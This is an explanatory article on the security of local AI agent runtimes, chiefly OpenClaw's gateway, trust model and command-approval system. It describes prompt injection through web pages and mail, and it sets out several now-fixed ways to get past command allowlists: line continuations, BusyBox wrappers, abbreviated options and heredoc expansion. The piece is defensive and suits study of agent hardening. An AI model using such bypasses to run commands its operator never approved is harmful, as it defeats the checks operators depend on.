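# Security of local AI agent runtimes: command execution, skills and gateway connections

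## What a local agent runtime is, and whom it trusts

A local agent runtime is a program on a person's own computer or server that lets a large language model act on that machine. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The runtime sends the model a request and background material, reads the output, and carries out any actions it specifies, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. It then passes the results back to the model and repeats this until the model returns a final answer. "Local" describes the runtime and the machine it acts on. The model often runs in a provider's data centre, and the runtime reaches it over the internet.

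*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, defines an autonomous agent by four properties. The agent keeps state between interactions, makes multi-step plans toward a user's goal, invokes external tools, and can act without a person approving every step. A chatbot that only converses has no tools or lasting state. An ordinary automation, such as a script that backs up a folder every night, has no language model choosing its steps.

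For security, the more important difference is between an agent runtime and ordinary software. In a conventional application, the code determines what the program does, and an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a bug in how it handles input. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, point out that in an agent "the model's output is itself a control signal". If the model produces a well-formed request to delete a directory, the runtime receives the same request whatever led the model to produce it. So anyone who can influence the text the model reads has some influence over what the machine does, and may not need a bug in the runtime.

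OpenClaw, which is open source, is the best-known local agent runtime. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it went by Warelay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, among other names, before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. People talk to it through messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. Li and colleagues report that it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by late April 2026. People can star a project without installing it, so the figure measures attention better than use. The OpenClaw Foundation, which now looks after the project, released version 2.0 (formally 2026.8.1) on 30 August 2026. Comparable runtimes include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both aimed mainly at programmers, and NanoClaw, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw that runs its agents in containers.

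### One request, from message to result

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a long-running control server. Messaging channels, client programs and other devices connect to it over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so that either end can send data at any time. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway listens by default on loopback, the address a machine uses to connect to itself. A machine or device that can execute commands for the gateway connects to the same server and declares itself a node. The operator is the person who owns and configures the system, and the runtime acts with that person's authority.

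The table follows the division into seven parts that Suwansathit and colleagues drew from the source code.

| Part | What it does | What reaches it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Channel adapters | Receive messages from each messaging service and check the sender | Messages from anyone who can write to the account |
| Gateway | Authenticates connections, queues requests, routes them | WebSocket and web connections |
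| Agent loop | Assembles the context, calls the model, dispatches tool calls | The model's output |
| Skills and plugins | Add instructions and code to the system | Text and code by third parties |
| Memory | Supplies conversation history and standing files | Text that earlier sessions left behind |
| Model provider | Returns text and tool calls | The assembled context |
| Local execution | Runs commands on a node or in a container | Command requests |

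Suppose the operator, while travelling, asks over Telegram how much disk space is left on a Mac at home, which is a node of the gateway. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against an allowlist of permitted senders, computes a session key that identifies the conversation, and puts the message in the gateway's queue. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the gateway then validates the request, looks up the session and immediately returns an identifier for the run, before any model has received the message. Requests in the same session run one at a time so that they cannot overwrite each other's history.

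Next the runtime assembles the context, which is everything the model will read on this turn. It takes OpenClaw's base prompt and adds the skills (folders of written instructions, often with scripts), the earlier conversation, and standing files from the agent's workspace. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to the user's history or to its own capabilities unless the runtime includes them in the context. The question about disk space may now be one line in a long text by several authors.

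The model responds either with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool call names the command tool, the Mac and a command that reports free space. The runtime checks the arguments against the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. This check catches errors such as a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but not an unwanted request that is well formed. A plugin (third-party code loaded into the runtime) can also intercept and block the call at this point.

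The runtime handles some tools, such as file reads and web fetches, inside its own process. A command for another machine goes to the node and is subject to both the gateway's policy on which commands nodes may receive and the node's own exec policy, which determines whether, where and with whose approval a command runs. In the code of April 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues found that the node compared the command's text with an allowlist, looked up the state of any approval, and then executed the command. The disk-space command runs directly on the Mac. If the operator had confined the agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits what a process can reach, the runtime would have started the command inside a Docker container. Some internal connections have changed since then. As of October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, tools that run inside the gateway send their requests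 straight through its router, without a second WebSocket connection, under the same limits on which operations they may call.

The node returns the output. The runtime trims it to fit, stores it in the session transcript and adds it to the context. It then calls the model again, and the model writes the reply that appears in Telegram. Harder tasks repeat this loop many times. In October 2026 the default time limit was 48 hours for each model attempt. Returning output to the model matters for security because text in that output, such as a log line or a fetched page, can influence the next tool call.

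### The security ideas involved

Prompt injection is text placed in something a model reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and hidden text on the page directs the agent to disclose what is in its context. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands strictly apart from data, but a language model receives both in one sequence of text, and nothing forces it to take commands from only one part of that sequence.

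Runtimes still try to mark which text is untrusted. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation says that the runtime wraps external text in labels identifying it as untrusted and removes character sequences that some self-hosted models treat as the start of a new speaker's turn. It also says that prompt injection "is not solved" and that system prompt instructions are "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement has to come from tool policy, approvals, sandboxes and allowlists.

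The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's access and abilities. Li and colleagues single out a combination sometimes called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. Hidden text in a web page can cause an agent with all three to read a secret and send it elsewhere. If the agent has neither private data nor outside connections, the same text can do little more than make a summary inaccurate.

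A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different authority and need checking. A message from a stranger's phone to the agent's WhatsApp account crosses a trust boundary. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels in October 2026 answered an unknown sender with a pairing code and did not process the message. Pairing is the step where the operator admits a new sender or device.

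Least privilege means giving each component only the authority its task needs. An agent that sorts mail into folders does not need permission to delete it. Ying and colleagues describe an incident, involving no attacker, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's entire inbox. When the conversation grew too long, the system automatically compressed it and dropped the user's instruction not to delete any emails. An instruction kept only in the context can be lost this way. A mail credential without delete permission would have prevented the deletion.

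Complete mediation requires checking every access. A runtime lacks it if a rule examines a command but not the further code that the command loads. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge this limit. Their approvals cover the exact request and, where possible, one local file, and the documentation recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where an operator needs a strong boundary. Suwansathit and colleagues see the same weakness across the whole architecture, because each layer, and often each place in the code, enforces trust separately, without a single policy that covers them all. An attacker can then combine several small gaps into one attack path, and repairing one layer may not block it.

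A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone who lacks it. The textbook case is a compiler on a shared computer, with permission to write to the billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Prompt injection can put an agent in the same position. Someone who writes a web page cannot read the operator's files, but the agent can, and the page can include a request for it to do so. If the only check is whether the agent may read the file, the request passes because the agent has that permission.

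### Whom OpenClaw trusts

OpenClaw's maintainers draw one trust boundary around each gateway. In May 2026 the documentation described a personal assistant with a single trusted operator inside that boundary. By July the maintainers had widened this to "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other". OpenClaw's *Security trust model* gave much the same definition in September, after version 2.0 added shared sessions.

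The wider wording admits more people but does not isolate them from one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools. Operators can give teammates named roles that limit their connections, but the maintainers describe these as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". As of September 2026, an unsandboxed agent with tools could by default read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. If users might attack one another, the only setup OpenClaw supports is a separate gateway for each, preferably with a separate operating-system account or machine.

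A session key selects the conversation a message belongs to, but knowing the key does not show that the sender is allowed to use that conversation. The maintainers never meant the key to authorise anything, so they close reports that treat a missing per-user check on session keys as a flaw. Giving each sender a separate conversation does not give each sender separate rights on the machine.

Paired nodes fall inside the same boundary. Once the operator has paired a laptop, anyone the gateway accepts as an operator can ask it to run commands, subject to the command policies of the gateway and the laptop. An attacker who steals an operator credential may therefore reach well beyond the machine that hosts the gateway.

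The model or agent "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model, according to a high-severity advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. The advisory concerned a tool through which an agent could change the gateway's stored configuration. The gateway used to block changes to a list of forbidden settings. Since version 2026.4.23, it has let agents use that tool to change only a short list of permitted settings.

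The defaults fit poorly with that principle. As of September 2026, commands on the gateway's host or on a node ran without approval prompts unless the operator tightened the exec policy, and the May documentation describes sandboxing as opt-in. With both defaults, a command that the model requests can do roughly whatever the account it runs under can do. If the gateway uses the same account, the command can ordinarily write to the gateway's configuration files directly, and OpenClaw treats anyone able to modify those files as a trusted operator. Keeping the model outside the boundary therefore depends on settings the operator has to choose.

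The maintainers call the permissive default "intentional UX". Their defences start with identity (who may talk to the agent), then scope (where and with what tools it may act), and finally the model, which they assume someone will manipulate. They argue that most failures are simple cases of somebody messaging the agent and the agent complying. This approach is reasonable for a single owner who controls who can write to the agent and would soon tire of approving every command. Ying and colleagues object that it treats local execution as safe, even though an agent running directly on the host has the same access to the disk as the user. OpenClaw's own documentation strengthens the objection by warning that injection can arrive through web pages, emails and attachments even when the operator is the only person who can message the agent. Identity checks don't prevent this, so only the limits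 on scope remain, and the default leaves the most powerful tool largely unrestricted.

The maintainers use the same trust model to decide what counts as a vulnerability. They close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe injection into a well-connected agent as an authorisation bypass. The two sides disagree partly about whether there was any authorisation to bypass. If the operator has allowed every command, a malicious command breaks no rule, and the maintainers have no faulty code to fix. The maintainers' approach is a workable way to sort bug reports, but it means that a default installation can suffer serious harm that never appears in an advisory.

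### Where an attacker can stand

Attacks on a runtime start from six positions, and they differ in what the attacker must already control.

An attacker can reach the agent without connecting to the gateway by writing a web page, an email or a document that the agent later opens. A similar attack is possible in group chats, where an allowlist determines who may trigger the agent. As of May 2026, OpenClaw by default still passed quoted replies and thread history to the model, even when they came from people not on the list.

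Pairing and allowlists are meant to keep strangers from messaging the agent, and their strength depends on how well the runtime recognises a sender. Suwansathit and colleagues traced a recurring flaw in the channel adapters to the way they admitted senders, which relied on identity fields that a messaging platform allows to change. An admitted sender, or someone impersonating one, can give the agent instructions directly, without hiding them in other text.

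A skill author persuades an operator to install a skill or plugin. A skill's instructions then enter the model's context as trusted guidance, and a plugin's code runs inside the gateway process. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* therefore covers ClawHub, the public registry from which operators install skills, as well as the runtime, the gateway and the messaging channels.

A web page open in the operator's browser poses a different danger from one the agent reads, because it may reach the agent without the model ever receiving the page's text. A script on the page runs in the browser on the operator's own machine, so it can try to contact the gateway even if the gateway listens only on loopback. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Oasis Security that a malicious page could hijack a local OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, without browser plugins or any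 explicit action by the user.

A network client connects to the gateway from another machine. On a normal installation, the loopback default blocks such connections. In October 2026, however, OpenClaw's container images still listened beyond loopback by default, and the documentation told operators to pair that setting with authentication. MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet in January 2026.

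The last position is another process on the same machine, such as malware or a program running under a different user account. OpenClaw stores session transcripts on disk, and any process with permission to access those files can read them. The gateway can also automatically approve pairing for a new device that connects directly over loopback, though the client must still authenticate to the gateway. File permissions are the main protection here, but they do not separate programs that run under the operator's own account.

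## How the runtime decides whether a command may run

When the model returns a tool call containing a shell command, such as the disk-space check on the Mac, OpenClaw uses three settings to decide how to handle it. The `host` setting determines where the command runs, `security` determines which commands the operator permits, and `ask` determines when somebody has to confirm. These definitions follow OpenClaw's *Exec tool* and *Exec approvals* as of November 2026.

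Host can be `sandbox`, `gateway` (the machine running the gateway), `node` (a paired device) or `auto`, the default. Under `auto`, a command goes to the sandbox if the session has one and to the gateway machine otherwise. Sandboxing is opt-in, so on a fresh installation `auto` sends commands to the gateway machine. If a request explicitly names the sandbox and there isn't one, OpenClaw rejects the command.

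The security and ask settings apply to commands that run outside the sandbox. Security can be `deny` (block everything), `allowlist` (permit only commands that match the agent's allowlist) or `full` (do not require a match). Ask can be `off` (no ordinary prompts), `on-miss` (prompt when nothing on the allowlist matches) or `always` (prompt for every command).

For a command on the gateway or a node, the decision runs roughly like this:

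1. Check that the agent has the command tool at all. A messaging-only tool profile removes it, however permissive the exec policy is.
2. Work out the host.
3. Combine the policy in OpenClaw's configuration with the one stored on the executing machine, and keep the stricter.
4. If security is `deny`, stop. If it is `allowlist`, compare the command with the list.
5. Use ask to determine whether the command needs a prompt. If it does, wait for an answer or apply the fallback.
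6. Just before launch, check the current policy again and, for an approved command, check that nothing covered by the approval has changed.

By version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw's preferred configuration was a single `mode` setting that selects a pair of security and ask values. The table shows the outcome of each mode and of two pairs that have no corresponding mode.

| Mode | Security | Ask | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
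|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | `deny` | `off` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | `allowlist` | `off` | Runs | Blocked |
| `ask` | `allowlist` | `on-miss` | Runs | A person decides |
| `auto` | `allowlist` | `on-miss` | Runs | A reviewing model decides, or refers it to a person |
| `full` | `full` | `off` | Runs | Runs |
| none | `allowlist` | `always` | A person decides | A person decides |
| none | `full` | `always` | A person decides | A person decides |

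An allowlist entry names a program by its path or a bare name, and can also restrict its arguments. Each agent has its own list. A few text filters, such as `head` and `wc`, run without an entry as long as they only process text piped into them. A setting that operators can switch off treats any program that a known skill refers to as allowlisted on nodes. Keeping it off is better for operators who want to know exactly what is on the list.

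### Two policies, and the stricter one wins

The configuration contains the requested policy, and the machine that executes the command has its own policy, which OpenClaw calls the host approvals document. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* defines the effective policy as the stricter of the two. If the host's document omits a field, the configured value applies. From strictest to least strict, the values for the security setting are `deny`, `allowlist` and `full`, and those for the ask setting are `always`, `on-miss` and `off`.

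Suppose the configuration requests `full` and `off`, while the Mac's own document has `allowlist` and `always`. The Mac then applies `allowlist` and `always`, so even the disk-space check produces a prompt. The operator has to loosen both policies to remove prompts from a machine.

A node's approvals document lets someone set stricter rules for a personal laptop than for the gateway that sends it work. This protects well against an overly broad gateway setting, but less well against a stolen operator credential, because operators can edit the document remotely through the gateway.

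The model can't loosen the policy through the tool call either. A call may include its own `ask` value, but OpenClaw uses it only to tighten the policy, and ignores it for requests from a messaging channel when the host's `ask` setting is `off`. OpenClaw has been less consistent about calls that name a host. In July 2026, a sandboxed session under `auto` could still send a command to a node by naming one. By November, OpenClaw rejected both `node` and `gateway` from such a session.

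The one exception to the stricter-policy rule is a per-session mode, also called `full`, described in OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. Only someone with the gateway's administrator scope may select it. In this mode, commands on the gateway bypass the host's approvals document. If the user tightens the security setting for one message, the host's limits apply again for that message, but tightening only the ask setting doesn't restore them. An operator who relies on the host document as a minimum restriction that always applies therefore needs to know who holds the administrator scope.

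Elevated mode, which runs a command on the host instead of in the sandbox, used to be a second way to bypass the rule. In April 2026, its `full` setting skipped approvals for the whole session. By July, it skipped them only if both policies already resolved to `full` and `off`, so it no longer overrides stricter host settings.

### When nobody can answer

The `askFallback` setting determines what OpenClaw does when a command needs approval but no approver can be reached. `deny` blocks the command, and `allowlist` runs it only if it matches the allowlist. In July 2026, `full` allowed the command. By November, `full` added no limit of its own but the security setting still applied, so a command missing from the allowlist failed if security was `allowlist`.

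Approval requests that reach someone expire after 30 minutes by default. The runtime then applies the fallback, according to the main page on approvals, or denies the request, according to the advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. Under the current default fallback, the result is the same.

The default fallback has changed, and older guides are unreliable about it. The April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists the default as `deny` in its introduction but `full` in its section on running without approvals. The text for OpenClaw 2026.5.7 still listed `full`. By July an omitted fallback meant `deny`, and that remained true in November. If the `full` default was in force in the spring, an operator who had turned prompts on but had not set the fallback could have had unlisted commands run when nobody was there to review them. Upgrading may not fix this, because the preset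 that turns approvals off explicitly writes `full` into the host's document. `openclaw approvals get` prints both policies and the effective result.

The defaults for `security` and `ask`, by contrast, became more permissive. An early OpenClaw design document put `deny` and `on-miss` on the gateway and nodes. An older version of OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, apparently from before April 2026, had `allowlist` and `on-miss`. Version 2026.4.2 changed the defaults to `full` and `off` for both kinds of host, and they were still the same in November 2026.

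### Three commands under two configurations

An agent might request commands like these three on the gateway machine. `git status` lists changed files in a project, `python3 report.py` runs a local script, and `git status && rm -r old-photos` lists the changed files and then deletes a folder.

Under the documented default (`full`, `off`, no sandbox), all three run immediately. OpenClaw doesn't require an allowlist match or prompt the user, so it never uses the fallback. It also skips a preliminary check for common mistakes in Python scripts.

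Suppose the operator has applied OpenClaw's built-in `cautious` preset, which sets host to `gateway`, security to `allowlist`, ask to `on-miss` and the fallback to `deny`. The allowlist contains only the full path of `git`.

The first command resolves to that path and runs without a prompt. The second is a miss because `python3` isn't on the list. OpenClaw identifies `report.py` as the one local file involved, records its contents and prompts the operator. If the operator approves and the script hasn't changed, the command runs.

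The third command starts with a permitted program, but OpenClaw splits the chain at `&&` and requires every part to match a permitted program. Because `rm` doesn't match, the whole request goes to the operator. If the operator doesn't respond, the folder isn't deleted and the agent is told that the command did not run.

The second configuration only shifts the decision about the deletion to the operator, who can still approve it when tired. The allowlist can also fail if the runtime parses a command incorrectly or a permitted program accepts dangerous arguments. Still, unlike the default, this configuration gives the operator a chance to stop the third command.

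### The case for the default, and against it

OpenClaw's maintainers argue that a single trusted owner shouldn't have to approve an assistant's every step. The May 2026 documentation describes approvals as "guardrails for operator intent" and tells operators to tighten the policy only when their threat model calls for it. Approvals can also block unattended work. Release notes for OpenClaw 2026.4.1 describe scheduled jobs that could not continue because they needed an approval and had no way to reach anyone who could give it. People who meet this problem tend to switch approvals off anyway.

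OpenClaw also refuses to run an interpreter command under an approval when it can't tie the command to exactly one local file, as with many package scripts. A developer who builds software through such scripts would run into frequent refusals, with no option to approve the commands.

However, the exec policy does nothing to limit the risk of prompt injection under `full` and `off`. The maintainers' documentation recommends allowlists over `full` where possible, and the hardened baseline in the May text sets security to `deny` and ask to `always`. OpenClaw's built-in security audit also flags `full`, though the maintainers describe the finding as a warning about a broad setting, not proof of a bug.

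For an agent that opens web pages or mail, the earlier `allowlist` and `on-miss` settings were the better starting point, and returning to them has become less disruptive since `auto` arrived. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* now recommends `auto` for coding agents because a reviewing model handles many of the misses that would otherwise interrupt a person, though this does not show how good the model's decisions are.

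### What an approval covers

In April 2026, the approval dialog showed the command and its arguments, the working directory, the agent's ID, the program's full path, and the host and details of its policy. The operator could allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it.

OpenClaw then has to make sure that it runs what the operator approved, because an approval prompt can stay open for half an hour and what the command would run can change in that time. Suppose the operator reads `report.py`, finds it harmless and approves the command. If the agent rewrites the script with its file tools before the command starts, the machine runs code the operator never saw. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Even if the script is unchanged, someone could cause the same problem by placing a different program called `python3` in a folder that the system searches first, or by changing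 the working directory so that `report.py` refers to another file.

OpenClaw binds the approval to the exact arguments, the working directory and any environment variables set for the command. The approval is also tied to the identity of the programs involved and, where OpenClaw can identify one, a single local script. OpenClaw records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, for a program file that the account can modify, but only the resolved location for a protected file. It repeats these checks before launch and refuses to run the command if a program or the script has changed. It also rechecks the current policy, so an operator can stop the command by withdrawing permission while the prompt is open, but not once the command has started.

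The gateway uses a stored plan for commands that run on a node. Before the approval prompt appears, the node records the command, directory and session in this plan, and the gateway forwards it after approval. In July 2026, OpenClaw rejected the run if the caller had changed any of these details in the meantime. By November, it ignored such changes and ran the stored version, though it still rejected changed environment variables. Both methods prevent an approval for one command from being used for another, but the older one had the small advantage of visibly refusing an attempt to swap the command.

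Two flaws from the spring of 2026 show how precise the binding has to be:

- OpenClaw's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* concerned commands wrapped inside another program. The prompt could display only the inner command while the node executed the outer wrapper as well. An attacker who could place a wrapper program on the machine, and get the agent to use it, could run code that the operator had never seen. Version 2026.3.11 fixed this.
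- OpenClaw's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* describes a mismatch in how two parts of the code treated the names of environment variables. Some names accepted on Windows dropped out of the approval record but still reached the command when it ran, so an approved command could start with values chosen by an attacker. Version 2026.4.2 fixed it.

In the first case the operator approved the wrong description. In the second the description was right, but the record behind it was incomplete.

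Some gaps remain by design. The binding doesn't cover further code that a script loads, and the release notes for OpenClaw 2026.8.1 list the interpreter itself as another possible source of behaviour outside the binding. There is a narrower gap on nodes. If a command starts a shell that starts other programs, OpenClaw doesn't check the identity of those programs until the approved request reaches the node. It won't notice if one is replaced before then, for example while a person is deciding whether to approve the command.

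### What "allow always" stores

A lasting approval is more dangerous than a one-time approval because it also applies to commands that nobody has seen yet. OpenClaw changed what a lasting approval means at least three times in 2026.

Before version 2026.4.1, "allow always" behaved like "allow once", which was inconvenient but safe. From that version, it saved a lasting approval. According to the April documentation, this was an allowlist entry that matched the program's path and left the operator to judge the arguments. On that description, choosing "always" for one harmless Python script permitted every Python script. By July, entries saved this way could record exact arguments. Since 2026.8.1, they cover both the exact arguments and the working directory, so running the same command in another folder prompts again. On upgrade, OpenClaw deactivates older generated entries but leaves handwritten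 ones unchanged.

When the approved command begins with a helper that starts another program, such as `timeout` or `nice`, OpenClaw stores a lasting approval for the inner program. Otherwise, the approval might cover anything that the helper can start. If OpenClaw can't unwrap the command safely, it stores no approval. When `ask` is set to `always`, OpenClaw prompts even for commands with stored approvals.

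Scheduled jobs on the gateway get a separate kind of permission, the standing grant, which covers one agent, one job and one exact operation. The command, directory and environment must match byte for byte. If someone changes the substance of the job, the grant stops working, even if they later change it back. Otherwise it lasts until somebody revokes it or until it reaches an expiry period, if the operator has configured one. A standing grant can keep a night-time job from stalling while permitting much less than `full` does, provided that somebody is connected to approve the first run.

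### How other runtimes arrange their permissions

Claude Code combines permission modes with rules, which the operator can add to allow, deny or ask about particular tools. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the mode for reviewing every action is called Manual, and its configuration value is `default`. The least restrictive mode is `bypassPermissions`. Deny rules block tools in every mode, but allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` because it already approves whatever they would allow. Claude Code automatically approves writes to the protected paths Anthropic lists only in `bypassPermissions` and in planning sessions where bypass is available.

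Docker's *Permissions* describes a similar order for Docker's agent runtime. The runtime checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If no rule matches, the session's safety mode determines the outcome.

With OpenClaw's three exec settings, an operator can remove the command tool entirely or limit it to an allowlist, but can't permit everything except a few named commands. Claude Code has deny rules, so an operator who wants very few prompts can still block specific commands. These rules offer limited protection because the same destructive command can usually be written in many ways, and a rule has to recognise each of them. An allowlist fails more safely because a command that nobody anticipated won't match it and so isn't allowed automatically.

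According to OpenClaw's documentation, OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for when to request approval, which reviewer handles the request, and what the sandbox lets a command reach. When an operator chooses `auto` in OpenClaw, a typical Codex session requests approval when it needs one, sends the request to an automatic reviewer, and limits writing to the workspace. The `auto` setting also overrides the combination of no approvals and full disk access, which OpenClaw's maintainers class as unsafe. Because the sandbox is set separately from approvals, it can stay in place when the approval step fails, so a mistaken approval or a missing prompt does less damage.

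OpenClaw has moved towards the same arrangement with its session modes, which set a file boundary and a reviewer together. A `read-only` session can't run commands at all. `guarded` confines file access to the session's folder and sends unlisted commands to a person, `workspace` keeps the same file boundary but sends those commands to a reviewing model, and `full` removes both limits. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* points out that in a read-only session the runtime doesn't offer the model its own tools for editing files. The model then can't use those tools to follow an injected instruction to overwrite a file. Unless someone selects or configures a mode, however, new sessions inherit the ordinary exec policy, which by default is `full` and `off`.

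OpenClaw can also use Claude Code as its engine, in which case two sets of permissions apply to the same command. In July 2026, OpenClaw started Claude Code with `bypassPermissions` whenever OpenClaw's own policy was `full` and `off`. By November, it started Claude Code in the default mode and applied its own policy through hooks, which let outside code inspect a tool call before it runs. An operator who has configured one of the two systems therefore still needs to check which policy governs the combination.

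## Why a list of allowed commands can misjudge a command

In allowlist mode, OpenClaw decides whether to allow a command before it runs, using only the command's text. This assumes that the text shows which program will run and what it will do. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between the end of January and mid-April 2026. They assigned 77 to the exec policy and attribute that cluster to this one assumption.

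Flaws of this kind affected only operators who had replaced the default `full` setting with an allowlist and expected it to hold.

Take `python3 report.py *.csv > summary.txt`, which runs a script on every CSV file in a folder and saves the output. Five things happen between the text and the result:

1. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, splits the line into words and picks out symbols with a special meaning. Here `>` tells it to write the output to a file.
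2. The shell expands some of the words. It replaces `*.csv` with the names of the matching files, so the script receives arguments that appear nowhere in the text.
3. The shell searches a series of folders, called the PATH, for a program named `python3` and uses the first one it finds.
4. That program interprets its options and arguments by its own rules.
5. Because the program is an interpreter, it then runs code, namely whatever `report.py` contains at that moment.

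A checker has to predict all five steps, and the rules differ between systems. The advisory database of GitLab, a code-hosting company, lists a flaw on Windows nodes where the allowlist check did not account for how the Windows command prompt reads special characters, so a command that passed the check could trigger further operations. Another entry concerns the third step, where OpenClaw had accepted PATH settings from untrusted sources, so a permitted name could lead to the wrong program.

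### Three flaws fixed in February 2026

In a Unix shell, a backslash at the end of a line is a line continuation, which makes the shell delete the line break and join the two lines. Inside double quotes, OpenClaw's parser treated the backslash and line break as an ordinary escaped character. A command can contain a nested command, whose output the shell inserts into the outer one, and the parser missed nested commands that formed only after the lines were joined. The shell then ran a program that was not on the list. GCVE's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, lists 2026.2.22 as the repaired version. Since that version, the analysis fails whenever it finds a line continuation, so the command can't be approved based on the allowlist.

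The second flaw involved BusyBox and Toybox, which each pack many standard utilities, including a shell, into a single program file and use the first argument to choose which one to run. OpenClaw identified the tool by its file alone. If an operator chose "allow always" for one harmless shell command run through BusyBox, OpenClaw stored the path of BusyBox itself, and later shell commands run the same way needed no approval. OpenClaw could already identify commands run through helpers such as `nice`, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that the maintainers had to write a new module for programs like BusyBox. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw's exec allow-always can be bypassed via unrecognized multiplexer shell wrappers* (2026), version 2026.2.23 fixed the flaw by identifying commands run through BusyBox and Toybox as well.

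That repair was incomplete. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026) records that, until version 2026.4.12, the same two programs could still obscure which tool an approval covered. The later repair treats them as opaque script runners and refuses invocations that it can't bind safely.

The third flaw arose because GNU command-line tools accept a shortened option name as long as only one option begins that way. OpenClaw kept a list of forbidden options for each of its "safe" text utilities, but compared names exactly and let unknown ones through, so a shortened name passed the check and the utility still accepted it. One of the forbidden options makes `sort` start another program to compress its temporary files, so a `sort` command that passed the check could launch other programs. According to GCVE, the operator had to be using `allowlist` with `on-miss` and had to have added `sort` to the safe utilities.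 Version 2026.2.23 expands each abbreviation to the full name before checking it, and refuses names that are unknown or ambiguous.

The same mistake appeared elsewhere in the code. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a July advisory, reports that the allowlist parser did not recognise shortened option names in PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. The earlier fix for GNU tools did not cover PowerShell, which has its own rules for abbreviation.

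### Expansion, and CVE-2026-44115

Shell expansion caused a separate series of flaws. In February 2026, GitLab's *OpenClaw exec approvals* described how OpenClaw checked the arguments of safe utilities as written, then passed the command to a real shell that expanded wildcards and variables. A utility meant to process only piped text could therefore read any file the account had access to, without an approval prompt. OpenClaw now makes the shell treat these arguments as literal text.

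CVE-2026-44115 concerned heredocs, which are blocks of text embedded in a command and passed to a program as input. The shell either passes the text on unchanged or expands it first, depending on how the command marks the start of the block. Expansion can include running commands nested in the text. OpenClaw's analysis missed this expansion, so a command could begin with a permitted program and still run something else from its embedded text.

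Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs* lists versions up to 2026.4.21 as affected and 2026.4.22 as fixed. OpenClaw's analysis now tracks the heredoc, rejects expansion where the shell would perform it, and still permits literal text. It also has to reject line continuations in unquoted heredocs, a problem fixed for double quotes two months earlier. The Hacker News reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and describes the flaw as one of four that the security company Cyera combined into a single attack.

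Shell expansion caused the same error on nodes running Unix-like systems. GitLab's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (2026) describes how a value that looked like a single harmless argument could expand into several words, one of which the utility took as a file name. Corgea lists versions before 2026.5.18 as affected. According to the advisory, the flaw is limited to nodes the operator had already paired and to commands that OpenClaw would approve automatically. This was the second place in OpenClaw with this error, and the first had a published repair.

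### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to refuse whatever the parser can't handle. In November 2026, according to OpenClaw's documentation, the allowlist rejected nested commands, even inside double quotes, and did not support redirection. The CSV example above would fail because of its `>`, even with `python3` on the list. The companion app for Mac is stricter, and treats any raw shell text containing a pipe as an allowlist miss unless the shell itself is on the list. There, `git status | head` needs approval even if both programs are permitted. An operator tired of these approval requests can stop them by adding the shell to the list, but this also removes most of the protection.

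OpenClaw can look inside wrappers such as `nice` only if it recognises them. At the end of March, OSV's *OpenClaw has a gateway exec allowlist allow-always bypass via unregistered /usr/bin/script wrapper* (2026) reported that `script` was missing from its list of known wrappers. As with BusyBox, one approval could cover later commands with different contents. Any Unix system has many programs that can start others, and users install more, so the maintainers can't expect to list them all.

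A check can recognise a wrapper and still misjudge the command. OSV's *OpenClaw has exec allowlist/safeBins policy-runtime mismatch via env -S wrapper interpretation* (2026) describes a case where OpenClaw's analysis extracted and approved an inner command, but OpenClaw then ran the original line, which the wrapper split differently. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw has built the command it runs from the same list of arguments it checked, and it blocks wrappers that would reinterpret them. This fix is better than adding another entry to a list because it removes one of the two interpretations that could differ.

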